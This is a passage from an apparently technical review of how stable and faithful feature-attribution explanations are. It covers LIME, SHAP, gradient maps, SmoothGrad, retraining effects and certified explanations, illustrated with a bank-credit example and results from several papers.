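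### Attributions for large language models

For a large language model, an attribution scores how much each part of the prompt contributed to the answer. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) tests a method related to LIME by adding one token (a word or piece of a word) to the end of each of ten prompts. The average Jaccard overlap between the sets of important tokens before and after the change was 0.62 for GPT-3.5 and 0.45 for Llama 3.1 70B, both now old models. If each set had five tokens, about four would have stayed the same for GPT-3.5 and about three for Llama.

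*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports more stable results, with paraphrased prompts changing the rankings only modestly. It also shows that some stable explainers split credit between repeated pieces of content. If a prompt contains a decisive fact twice, each copy can look less important than it is, and the explanation will be consistently misleading.

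Both sets of figures compare only attributions. They don't show how often the attribution changed while the answer stayed the same, so they are weaker evidence on that point than the older tests with fixed labels.

### Reasons that the model states itself

A language model can also list reasons for its answer without using an explainer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model generates these reasons in the same way as its answers, without access to information about how it reached those answers. A change in the stated reasons is therefore not evidence that the model used the input differently, and an attribution can change while the stated reasons stay the same.

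A model's stated reasons also need a noise floor. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked language models to match clients with financial advisors and to name the three features that mattered most. When the models could use their own words, an average of 93% of the three positions changed between repeated queries with the same input. This fell to 24% when they had to choose from a fixed list of feature names. Most of the apparent instability came from differences in wording, such as "age" in one list and "the client's age" in the next, which is the matching problem again and is solved by fixed names. In a second task, rating the risk of prompts, the figures were 86% and 24%.

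In *MEDEQUALQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing a patient's pronouns changed the reasons GPT-4.1 gave for a diagnosis. They rewrote 2,000 medical questions with different pronouns and made further versions that each left out one symptom or condition. They then converted the model's written reasoning into vectors and compared it across pronouns. The average similarity was between 0.844 and 0.856, depending on the pair of pronouns. In some cases the diagnosis stayed the same but the model gave a different symptom as the decisive one or left out a step in the treatment.

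However, Ghosh and colleagues didn't compare these cases with repeated answers to an unchanged question. The three averages are nearly identical, as we would expect if ordinary variation between answers caused most of the difference. Changing the pronoun can also change the medical facts, since some conditions are more common in women than in men. The similarity score is a rough measure because it can fall when only the tone changes.

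Programming problems make it easier to check whether the answer stayed the same, because one can run the code. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six language models 50 problems and replaced ordinary words with obscure technical terms, up to ten times per problem. In one problem, "characters" became "glyphs" and later "phonemes", but all six models still wrote code that split the text at spaces. Ismailov and Asanova also measured how far the written reasoning moved from the original version. More than half of the explanations that had changed noticeably still came with code that passed the original tests.

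This is a clear example of a model giving new reasons for the same answer, but some of the edits changed the meaning. Phonemes are units of sound, so a model that kept the old code may have been ignoring the new instructions. The models also ran at a setting that makes their text vary between runs, so some of the reasoning may have changed even without an edit.

Pawar and colleagues also compared the model's stated reasons with each feature's measured influence, by changing one feature at a time and checking how often the recommended advisor changed. In 57.6% of cases, at least one feature the model hadn't named had more influence than the least influential of the three it had named. Chance probably inflates this figure, because each feature got only three trials and the comparison sets the highest of 15 uncertain scores against the lowest of three. Measuring the two features being compared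 again in new trials would show how much of the gap is real.

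## Deciding what an unstable explanation tells you

When Yang and colleagues replaced "fine" with "refined" in a film review, BERT predicted the same label, but the three words that the gradient method ranked highest changed. Researchers disagree about what such a change shows. The network may have become sensitive to different words, or it may have reached the same label from different evidence. The explainer may instead be unreliable, which is the only case in which a better explainer would help.

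### Blaming the explainer

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider robustness a basic requirement for explanations, partly because people may use an explanation to predict what the model would do with slightly different data, such as an applicant's data after a small pay rise. People can use a LIME surrogate this way only if it stays roughly the same for very similar applicants.

According to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, this kind of test assumes that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. If that is true, an explainer that gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs must be unfaithful. They describe the assumption as a working assumption of the field and leave open whether it is valid.

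The test assumes that similar decisions come from similar reasoning. This is true of a linear model, which uses the same weights everywhere, so a jump in its explanation has to come from the explainer. It is false for a bank that scores applicants by the larger of two debts, because moving a small amount from one debt to the other can change which debt determines the score without changing the score itself. The assumption can also fail when a model has several sufficient reasons for one answer, or when a label covers a wide range of scores.

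Jacovi and Goldberg also think that searching for counterexamples is unproductive. Every explanation simplifies the model and loses information, so some inputs will always have a misleading explanation. They would rather know for which models, tasks and inputs an explainer is faithful enough to use.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that whether an explanation should be robust can depend on its purpose. Suppose an image network relies partly on the animal and partly on background noise, and the relevant noise differs from image to image. They think an explanation for debugging the network should probably include the noise, while one for understanding what distinguishes the animals should leave it out and may then need to be more robust than the network itself. However, leaving out the noise would hide a defect that the network's developers need to know about.

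### Blaming the network

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked gradient maps, but they conclude that the network is fragile and the method works as intended, because each map correctly measured the network's sensitivity at its own input.

This defence is hard to dispute as a claim about slopes, but a doctor who asks why a network called an image malignant isn't asking for the slope at that exact image. A correct gradient can still be a poor answer, because it can be zero for a feature that accounts for the whole score. The defence also doesn't apply to LIME or to SHAP with sampled coalitions, because their attributions contain sampling error. Ghorbani and colleagues don't think their defence makes the problem harmless, and they advise caution when using such maps.

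### The same answer from different evidence

Ju, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) that an unchanged label is little evidence of how a model reached it. With two classes, even a model that guessed at random would keep its label half the time. If the model used different evidence, a faithful explanation has to change, and a stability test would wrongly count that change against the explainer.

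To show that this can happen, they trained a two-part model on film reviews. The first part selects 20% of the words, and the second predicts the label from those words alone. They then searched for synonym replacements that changed the selection as much as possible without changing the label. After they replaced 10% of the words, the new selection had no words in common with the original selection in 31.8% of the reviews, even though synonyms counted as the same word. With 20% replaced, the share was 50.5%.

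The texts average about 19 words, so the model selects about four. Two random selections of four words out of 19 would share no words 35% of the time. Replacing about two words therefore made a complete mismatch almost as common as it would be by chance.

However, this is a worst case in a model built for the experiment. The first part of the model reads the whole review and could choose a label before it selects any words, so the selected words are not a complete record of the model's reasoning. The experiment also doesn't rule out a faulty explainer in other cases, because a poor explainer would produce unstable explanations too. Ju and colleagues suggest testing explainers on networks trained to resist adversarial examples and leaving out low-confidence predictions. Both make it less likely that the model's evidence changed.

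### An attempt to separate the two

In *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, Tang, Chen and Ji (2022) tested whether the model or the explainer causes the instability. They used LIME and two versions of SHAP to explain the predictions of three text classifiers, including BERT, on four datasets. In one condition, they added random noise to the vectors that represent the words, which affects both the model and the explainer. In the other, they added noise only to the model's output probabilities, which affects the explainer but not the model.

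Noise in the word vectors changed the word rankings, and more noise changed them more. Noise in the probabilities did not change the rankings or the top five words, even at the highest noise level. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model is probably the main source of unstable explanations.

But their method may have been unable to detect an unstable explainer. Their formula gives each class its own noise value, but nothing indicates that this value differs between the altered texts LIME generates. If it doesn't, each probability P becomes (P + ε)/(1 + E), where ε is the noise for the predicted class and E is the total noise over all classes. LIME's intercept absorbs the added constant, and every coefficient is divided by 1 + E. Shapley values are also divided by 1 + E. The ranking of words by absolute value then can't change, however unreliable the explainer is.

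Adding fresh noise for every altered text would have been a real test, but the results don't fit that procedure. The noise had a standard deviation of up to 1, while probabilities range only from 0 to 1, so fresh noise should have greatly changed the coefficients that LIME fitted to 200 samples.

Tang and colleagues also simulated LIME's regression for sentences of 20 words and found a condition number between 5 and 7. This number limits how much larger a relative error in the model's outputs can become in the coefficients. They consider anything below 30 stable, but at 7, a 2% error in the outputs could become an error of about 14% in the coefficients, which is enough to swap the ranks of two words of similar importance.

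### Five checks, in order

When two similar inputs have the same label but different explanations, it is more reliable to rule out the possible causes one at a time, starting with the easiest check.

| Check | One possible result | Another possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the explainer on each input | The runs differ as much as the two inputs do: no evidence that the input mattered | The inputs differ more than the runs: go on |
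| Compute the attributions exactly, or with far more samples | The change disappears: it was sampling error | The change remains: go on |
| Compare the two scores | The score moved: part of the change is expected | The score hardly moved: the score doesn't account for the change |
| Test each explanation at both inputs | Each does better at its own input: the model relies on different features | One does better at both: the other explanation is probably wrong |
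| Retrain the model and compare | The explanations agree: the reasons probably reflect a pattern in the data | They differ: the reasons depend on the training run |

A change in the explanation that remains after an exact calculation can still come from the explainer. For example, LIME's bins can cause a change that more samples won't remove. If the change disappears when LIME uses different bins, the bins caused it.

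If the background data stay the same, the sum of SHAP's attributions must change by the same amount as the score they explain, so only the attributions' remaining change needs another explanation. If the score hardly changed, the cause may be a change in the network's internal representation of the input. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small network to separate two rings of points, then moved some of the points slightly. All the moved points kept their label, but the network's internal representation of some of them resembled that of the other class.

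One can test an explanation at an input by removing its top feature and measuring how far the score falls. For the bank that uses the larger debt, the gradient ranks the card first at (1.00, 0.99) and the car loan first at (0.99, 1.00). At the first input, removing the card debt lowers the score by 0.01, and removing the car loan changes nothing. At the second, the effects are reversed. Each explanation does better at its own input, so the model did switch from one debt to the other. If both explanations did equally well everywhere, as can happen when two features carry the same information, the test would not show whether the model had switched.

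The result can depend on how features are removed. Ju and colleagues compared three explainers for text by changing words according to each explainer's ranking. Leave-one-out, which deletes words, did best when the test deleted the highest-ranked words. A method that replaces words with likely alternatives did best when the test replaced the highest-ranked words in a similar way. A third method, which scores a group of words by blanking out the rest of the sentence, did best when the test blanked out the lowest-ranked words. Such a test therefore partly measures how closely an explainer resembles the test. Comparing two explanations from the same explainer should reduce this bias, but removing features in at least two ways is still safer.

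### Retraining the model

When we compare explanations before and after retraining, we also have to decide what should stay the same. Jacovi and Goldberg identify a second assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This assumption is no more reliable than the first. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that two models with practically the same accuracy can have contradictory attributions for the same input.

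In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that this can't always be avoided. Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio are closely correlated, and two equally good models rely on them in opposite orders. A faithful ranking has to match the model's order, and a complete ranking can't call the features tied. A ranking that does both must change when the bank replaces one model with the other, so it can't also be stable. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Their rankings cover whole datasets, but the argument also applies to any single applicant for whom two models rank the features in opposite orders.

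Small changes in the training data can also have a large effect. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on three datasets in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, then retrained them from the same starting weights on slightly different data. For the loan and income datasets, they added a little random noise to the training data. For the dataset on life expectancy by country, they first trained on data from before 2012, then added the later years. The table shows how often the top three features stayed the same and kept the same signs after retraining.

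| Explainer | Life expectancy | Loans | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 18% | 7% | 62% |
| SmoothGrad | 91% | 90% | 96% |
| LIME | 27% | 18% | 86% |
| Kernel SHAP | 13% | 19% | 65% |

Gradient maps don't vary between runs, so retraining must have caused all of their changes. The figures for LIME and Kernel SHAP probably include some run-to-run variation. The income data have only six features, which makes a match more likely. Some of the individual predictions may also have changed. Meyer and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy, but they didn't limit the comparison to cases where the predictions matched. They used all the test cases for the two gradient methods and 100 random ones for LIME and Kernel SHAP.

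Training choices made a large difference to explanation stability. With a stronger penalty on large weights, the average change in the gradients for the life expectancy data fell from 0.295 to 0.003. Some of this drop may reflect smaller gradients, but on the loan data a stronger penalty also made the top five features more consistent, and that measure doesn't depend on the size of the gradients. Replacing ReLU with a smooth softplus roughly halved the change, from 0.150 to 0.076. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and longer training of the original model made the explanations less stable.

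If retraining changes an explanation, the old and new explanations may each be accurate for the model they describe. The change is then a reason not to treat either explanation as a fact about the applicant or about credit risk in general, but it is not evidence against the explainer.

### Why a stable explanation can be wrong

Suppose a bank's model uses only the number of missed payments, and an explainer lists income, debt and age for every applicant. The explainer is perfectly stable, but removing all three features from an application would not change the score.

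Real explainers can fail in less obvious ways. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) notes that explanations of anomaly detectors can keep listing the same features even if those features have little influence on the output. Ozechi therefore uses stability as a diagnostic, not as proof of accuracy. SHAP with k-means backgrounds can repeat nearly the same error in every run, and attention rollout is stable partly because its maps are almost uniform.

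An accurate explanation sometimes has to change. If the relationship between income and loan default changes and a bank retrains its model to reflect this, an explanation that stayed the same would be suspicious.

Run-to-run variation is stronger evidence of an error than input sensitivity is. If two runs with the same model, input, settings and background data give different attributions, at least one must differ from the value the explainer is meant to estimate. If the input changed, both explanations may be correct. The same is true if the background data changed, because the two explanations then compare the applicant with different people.

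### When instability matters

How much harm a change in an explanation does depends on what the reader uses the explanation for. Elangovan and Ting argue that doctors will lose trust in a system that highlights different parts of the body for the same disease, even if its predictions stay accurate.

An applicant who receives the top three reasons for a refusal mainly needs the right three features. Their order matters less than a near-tie for third place, which can decide whether the applicant hears about a feature at all. The bank should therefore check how often there is a change in which three features are on the list, and whether any feature switches from a reason for the refusal to a reason against it. Caraker and colleagues warn that if a notice under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives income as the main reason, that reason may depend only on the training seed.

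An auditor who wants to know how much age contributes to people's scores needs the magnitudes of the attributions. A stable ranking doesn't show that these are stable, because an attribution can double without changing its rank. Patel found large changes in SHAP's age attributions while the rankings hardly changed. Even a stable magnitude is easy to misread. In the bank example, integrated gradients gives the card debt an attribution of 1.00, the applicant's entire score, but paying off the card would lower the score by only 0.01 because the car loan is almost as large.

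Someone who needs **grounds for an appeal** has to show that something was wrong with the decision itself. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) points out that challenging a LIME or SHAP explanation only challenges an approximation of the model. It also argues that an explanation that varies arbitrarily between similar cases is worse than none, because it gives a false impression of transparency. That criticism is fair when the applicant has only the explanation. But if the bank has kept the model that made the decision, it can correct the disputed entry and rerun the model. If the refusal becomes an approval, the applicant has a strong case regardless of the explanation. The explanation then only suggests which entries to check first, and an unstable one may suggest the wrong ones.

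Someone who plans to apply again also needs the reasons for a refusal to still apply after the model is retrained. Meyer and colleagues describe an applicant who is refused mainly because of a low salary and then works to increase it. Meanwhile, the lender updates the model, and it now relies mainly on the credit score. The explanation may have been stable and correct on the day of the refusal, but the higher salary is now less likely to get the applicant a loan.

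## Making explanations more stable, and what it costs

More samples and better background data reduce the differences between runs of LIME and SHAP, but they don't help when the explanation changes because the input did. In that case, one can average the explanation over nearby inputs, train a smoother model, combine several models, or look for a guarantee that covers part of the explanation. Some of these remedies reduce accuracy or faithfulness, and combining models brought no clear gain in stability.

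### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the input. For the bank that scores applicants by the larger of two debts, the gradient jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1) when an applicant moves 100 euros from the credit card to the car loan. Suppose SmoothGrad adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each debt. The card's averaged gradient is then the probability that the card debt is still the larger one in a noisy copy,

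Φ((x₁ − x₂) / (σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The √2 appears because both debts contain noise. The car loan gets the remainder.

| Noise σ | In euros | Card's gradient before the transfer | Card's gradient after the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

More noise makes the change smaller, but the two debts still swap places in the ranking at every noise level, so smoothing doesn't help an applicant who sees only the ranking.

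Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, derived a general limit on how fast the averaged gradient can change. For a model whose gradient never exceeds a certain length, the limit is proportional to that length divided by σ, so doubling the noise halves the limit. The number of features doesn't affect it. In the bank example, the averaged gradient changes fastest where the debts are equal, at a rate of about 0.56/σ, which also halves when the noise doubles.

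The same scaling holds for continuous LIME, a variant without bins, distance weights or a penalty. It draws normally distributed samples around the input and fits a linear surrogate to the model's scores. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, with unlimited samples, it gives the same attributions as SmoothGrad. For feature i, both equal cov(aᵢ, f(a))/σ², where a is the input plus noise of variance σ². For continuous LIME, this is the usual formula for a regression slope. Because continuous LIME has no bins, it also avoids the jumps that standard LIME's attributions make at bin edges.

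SmoothGrad also varies between runs when the number of copies is limited. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, people typically use 10 to 50 copies. In the bank example, each copy contributes either (1, 0) or (0, 1), so with 50 copies the card's average has a standard deviation of about 0.07. That is larger than the 0.06 change, from 0.53 to 0.47, at σ = 0.1. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 would take 2,500 copies. Smoother models need fewer, and about 200 were enough for the small networks that Agarwal and colleagues tested.

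Dombrowski and colleagues propose replacing ReLU with softplus only while computing the explanation. This method needs less computation because it takes a single pass through the network, and it resisted their attacks about as well as SmoothGrad. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed explanation directly, but both methods remained much harder to manipulate than the plain gradient.

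### What a smoothed map describes

The average of the gradients is also the gradient of the average score. SmoothGrad's map is therefore the gradient of a different model, one that averages the bank's scores over noisy copies of the application. At σ = 0.1, this smoothed model gives the applicant a score of 1.05 instead of the bank's 1.00. A small repayment on the car loan also changes the smoothed score, though it would not change the bank's actual score before the transfer.

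Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that gradient maps are often grainy because ReLU networks have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels, not because of noise. Smoothing the map removes fine detail that the network still uses.

They measure the loss by the explanation gap, which is the difference in expected frequency between the original and smoothed maps. Grainier maps have a higher expected frequency. The gap measures blurring but can miss other errors. For example, moving a map sideways would leave its frequencies unchanged even if the map then highlighted the wrong object.

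Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest smoothing the network instead, by training it with a rounded version of ReLU. The plain gradient map is then less grainy and still describes the network that makes the predictions. In tests on three image datasets, with ten training runs per setting, more rounding gave smoother maps on average.

### Training a smoother network

In their May 2026 paper on learning rates, Mehrpanah and colleagues used Imagenette, a selection of ten ImageNet classes, to compare several ways to train a network with more stable gradient maps. For each image, they searched for the small change that turned the gradient map furthest from its original direction. Their sensitivity score runs from 0 to 2. A score of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees.

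| Method | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 | None |
| Smoother activation from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 | None |
| Smoother activation after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 | None |
| Penalty on long gradients | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 | About 4 times as slow |
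| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 | Extra passes |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 | Extra passes |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 | None |

Adversarial training uses images altered to increase the network's error. Sharpness-aware minimisation alters the weights instead of the images.

After Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced ReLU in the trained ResNet50, the network had the lowest sensitivity, but its accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance level with ten classes. Dombrowski and colleagues avoid this loss by using the original network for predictions and the smoothed one only for the explanation map. With too much smoothing, though, the map could describe a network that can no longer do the task.

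A high learning rate lowers the curvature indirectly, through its effect on the weights. Training changes the weights in steps proportional to the learning rate η. If the training error around a solution has a curvature above 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, so training can settle only where the error is flatter. The first layer multiplies inputs by weights, so a small change in the input has much the same effect as a small change in those weights. A network that hardly responds to changes in its weights therefore tends to respond less to changes in its input.

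Mehrpanah and colleagues turn this argument into a proof that relies on several assumptions. One is that the strength of the signal in each layer, relative to its sensitivity to the input, doesn't fall as the learning rate rises. They checked this assumption only on a small network for handwritten digits. The proof also concerns curvature, while the sensitivity score measures a change of direction, which depends on both curvature and the length of the gradient. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the proof.

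The rise in ResNet50's accuracy from 77% to 83% probably overstates the method's benefit, because the standard network was trained with a deliberately cautious learning rate. Training fails if the rate is too high, and the vision transformer needed a rate ten times lower for its last layer than for the rest. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained all the networks from scratch and left large pretrained ones for future work. To get similar gains for attention maps, they had to replace the usual attention formula, which rules out reusing pretrained weights.

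In Meyer and colleagues' experiments, higher learning rates also made explanations change more after retraining. A bank could therefore make its explanations less sensitive to a five-euro correction but more likely to change at the next model update.

Adversarial training can reduce accuracy far more than the table suggests. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026), it lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on Imagenette. The resulting gradient maps concentrated on fewer pixels and changed less when the researchers added noise to the images.

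However, relative output stability, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the raw score, got worse. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that explanations can fluctuate more even when the score hardly changes. But adversarial training may make the score steadier, which would raise the ratio even if the explanation changed no more than before.

Bhusal and colleagues try to reduce this problem by blurring the patterns inside the network during adversarial training. This improved relative output stability on all three datasets, for both gradient maps and integrated gradients, but the ordinary networks still did best in all six comparisons. On Imagenette, accuracy also fell further, to 66.6%. In a study, 65 participants rated the new maps as more trustworthy, but that doesn't show that the maps are more accurate.

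A penalty on large weights, known as weight decay, is simpler. For a model with a single neuron, Bhusal and colleagues prove a limit on how much the gradient can change. This limit is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so halving all the weights cuts the limit to a quarter. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also recommends weight decay. In Mehrpanah and colleagues' experiments, the learning rate affected curvature much more than weight decay did.

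*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) compares definitions of explanation quality and concludes that the robustness of explanations depends directly on the robustness of the model. The results for gradient maps mostly support this, but attention maps are an exception.

### Combining explanations

Averaging several explanations works well against random errors, which partly cancel out, but is less reliable against input sensitivity. In the bank example, averaging the gradient (1, 0) with the Shapley values (0.505, 0.495) gives about (0.75, 0.25), and the two numbers swap after the transfer. The average changes about half as much as the gradient, but about 50 times as much as the Shapley values alone.

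Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, combined explanations of three models on five tabular datasets. The models were a neural network, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each person the most common label among the most similar people in the training data. Each model had its own explainer. To get the combined explanation, they scaled the three attributions to the same length and averaged them.

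The researchers then made small, realistic changes to each person's data and kept only the versions that left every model's prediction unchanged. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the original and new explanations, in percent.

| Dataset | Nearest neighbours | Random forest | Neural network | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61 | 89 | 85 | 75 |
| Bank marketing | 52 | 74 | 79 | 66 |
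| Home loans | 71 | 81 | 84 | 78 |
| Breast cancer | 83 | 81 | 98 | 85 |
| White wine | 70 | 67 | 93 | 67 |

On every dataset, the combined explanation was less stable than the neural network's, and its stability was also below the average for the three models. One likely reason is that the attributions partly cancel when the models disagree. Several features can then have attributions close to zero, where a small change is enough to reorder them.

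The combined explanation also doesn't describe any one of the three models. If a bank decides with the neural network, an applicant needs an explanation of that network's decision, not an average that includes two models the bank never used. Vascotto and colleagues point out that averaging can hide a strong disagreement. If a feature's attribution is 0.2 in two models and −0.4 in the third, the average is zero, as if the feature had no effect in any of them.

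They hoped that stable explanations would at least identify people for whom the three models agree. On four of the datasets, the combined explanation's stability predicted agreement little or no better than chance. It did well on the cancer data, but the models disagreed about only four of the 50 patients in that test.

Vascotto and colleagues used DeepLIFT rather than LIME or SHAP to explain the neural network because its explanations were much more stable. On the income data, the correlations were 85% for DeepLIFT, 18% for LIME and 14% for SHAP, though some of the gap may come from random sampling.

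### Guarantees for the selected features

Some researchers try to certify stability, that is, to prove a limit on what can change. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use "stable" in a different sense. They keep the most important features, for example the top 25%, and blank out the rest. They call the explanation stable if the prediction stays the same when some of the blanked-out features are restored. In one example, a network recognised a loggerhead sea turtle from the parts of a photograph that LIME had selected, but restoring three more parts changed the label to "coral reef".

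The test estimates how often this happens:

1. Choose the largest number r of features to add.
2. List all the ways to add up to r features, and pick one at random.
3. Blank out the remaining features and check whether the model gives the same label as it did for the selected features alone.
4. Repeat this N times and calculate the share of trials in which the label stayed the same.

The share of trials in which the label stays the same estimates the stability rate. If the number of trials N is at least ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), the estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, 738 trials are enough for any model and any number of features. If the label stays the same in every trial, 59 trials are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of the possible additions change it.

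Jin and colleagues say their result with 59 trials certifies "hard stability", which normally means that no addition changes the label, but the guarantee is weaker than that. They divided each image into 196 patches and selected 49, which leaves 10,879 ways to add at most two more. More than 500 of these could still change the label.

Earlier certificates covered every possible addition, but only for a modified model that averages its predictions over copies of the input with randomly blanked features. If each copy keeps a quarter of the features, the guarantee covers at most two added features, and the modified model is less accurate. The sampling test works on the original model and handles larger additions. Milder averaging often raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy.

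The test doesn't compare the explanations of two similar inputs, so an applicant can't use it to find out whether a small correction would change the list of reasons. It also doesn't require the selected features to produce the model's original prediction. Suppose a bank's model refuses any application with most of its fields blank. Any small selection of features would then have a perfect stability rate as long as r is small, even for an applicant whose complete application the model approves.

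### Guarantees for the map itself

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify the explanation rather than the prediction. They make 100 noisy copies of an image, compute a map for each and mark the top K% of pixels. A pixel counts as important if it is in the top K% with a probability above a threshold τ, and as unimportant if it is outside with a probability above τ. The method gives no verdict on the other pixels. With noise of standard deviation σ, the verdicts stay the same for any change to the image shorter than

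R = σΦ⁻¹(τ).

With the paper's settings of σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.10. Each verdict holds with high statistical confidence rather than certainty, because the method estimates the probabilities from samples. The guarantee covers the combined result from the noisy copies, not the original map.

The guarantee also covers only very small changes. For a 224 by 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, the random noise in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiment has a length of about 12, more than 100 times the certified distance.

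The method could certify almost nothing for plain gradients and integrated gradients at the level of individual pixels. RISE, which hides random parts of the image, was among the most certifiable explainers and also located objects well. Anani and colleagues tested localization by putting four images of different classes into a grid and checking whether the certified pixels were in the right image.

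Explanations can have high certification rates and still be uninformative. Gradient maps from the last layer of ResNet-18 had very high rates because they formed nearly the same grid-like pattern for every image, but they located the right image no better than chance. In a test of faithfulness, removing the pixels they ranked highest still made the network's confidence fall sharply. Anani and colleagues suspect that removing pixels in a grid pattern disrupts the network wherever the object is, so this test can be misleading too.

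### Measuring faithfulness again

After any of these remedies, one should check whether the new explanation still describes the model. Because a constant explanation has the lowest possible sensitivity, Yeh and colleagues also measure infidelity, which tests how well an attribution predicts changes in the score:

average of (I·φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²,

where I is a random change subtracted from the input. The first term is the change in the score that the attribution predicts, and the second is the actual change.

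In experiments by Yeh and colleagues, moderate smoothing improved both measures. On handwritten digits, SmoothGrad lowered the maximum sensitivity of gradient maps from 0.86 to 0.23 and their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. Yeh and colleagues conclude that explanations can become more stable without becoming less faithful. This seems to contradict the 2025 paper by Mehrpanah and colleagues, but the result depends on how much the image is changed when faithfulness is measured. Yeh and colleagues used large changes, such as replacing the image with a noisy baseline.

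The bank example shows why the size of the changes matters. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the infidelity) in euros of debt for three explainers. Both debts change by random, normally distributed amounts with a standard deviation of either 10 or 1,000 euros.

| Explainer | Debts (1.00, 0.99), changes of 10 euros | Debts (1.00, 0.99), changes of 1,000 euros | Debts (1.00, 0.20), changes of 1,000 euros |
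|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 944 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | 6.7 | 668 | 0 |
| Always (0.5, 0.5) | 7.1 | 670 | 707 |

The gradient is exact for small changes, so smoothing makes the explanation worse. SmoothGrad is better for large changes because they often change which debt is larger. When the changes are normally distributed, no attribution has lower infidelity than SmoothGrad with σ equal to their standard deviation.

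*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) also found that the effect on faithfulness depended on the test. Its smoothing method, MeTFA, slightly lowered the faithfulness of some explainers on traditional measures but raised it considerably on measures designed to be robust to noise. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) argues that the right balance between faithfulness and robustness depends on the task. For example, someone who wants to know the effect of a ten-euro repayment needs a different explanation from someone planning to repay 1,000 euros.

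The constant explanation does almost as well as SmoothGrad for the applicant with nearly equal debts. Its error is obvious only for the applicant with debts of 10,000 and 2,000 euros, where the smaller debt has almost no effect on the score. A faithfulness check should therefore include inputs for which the model relies on clearly different features. It should also use the original model, because a smoothed map will score well on the smoothed model it describes.
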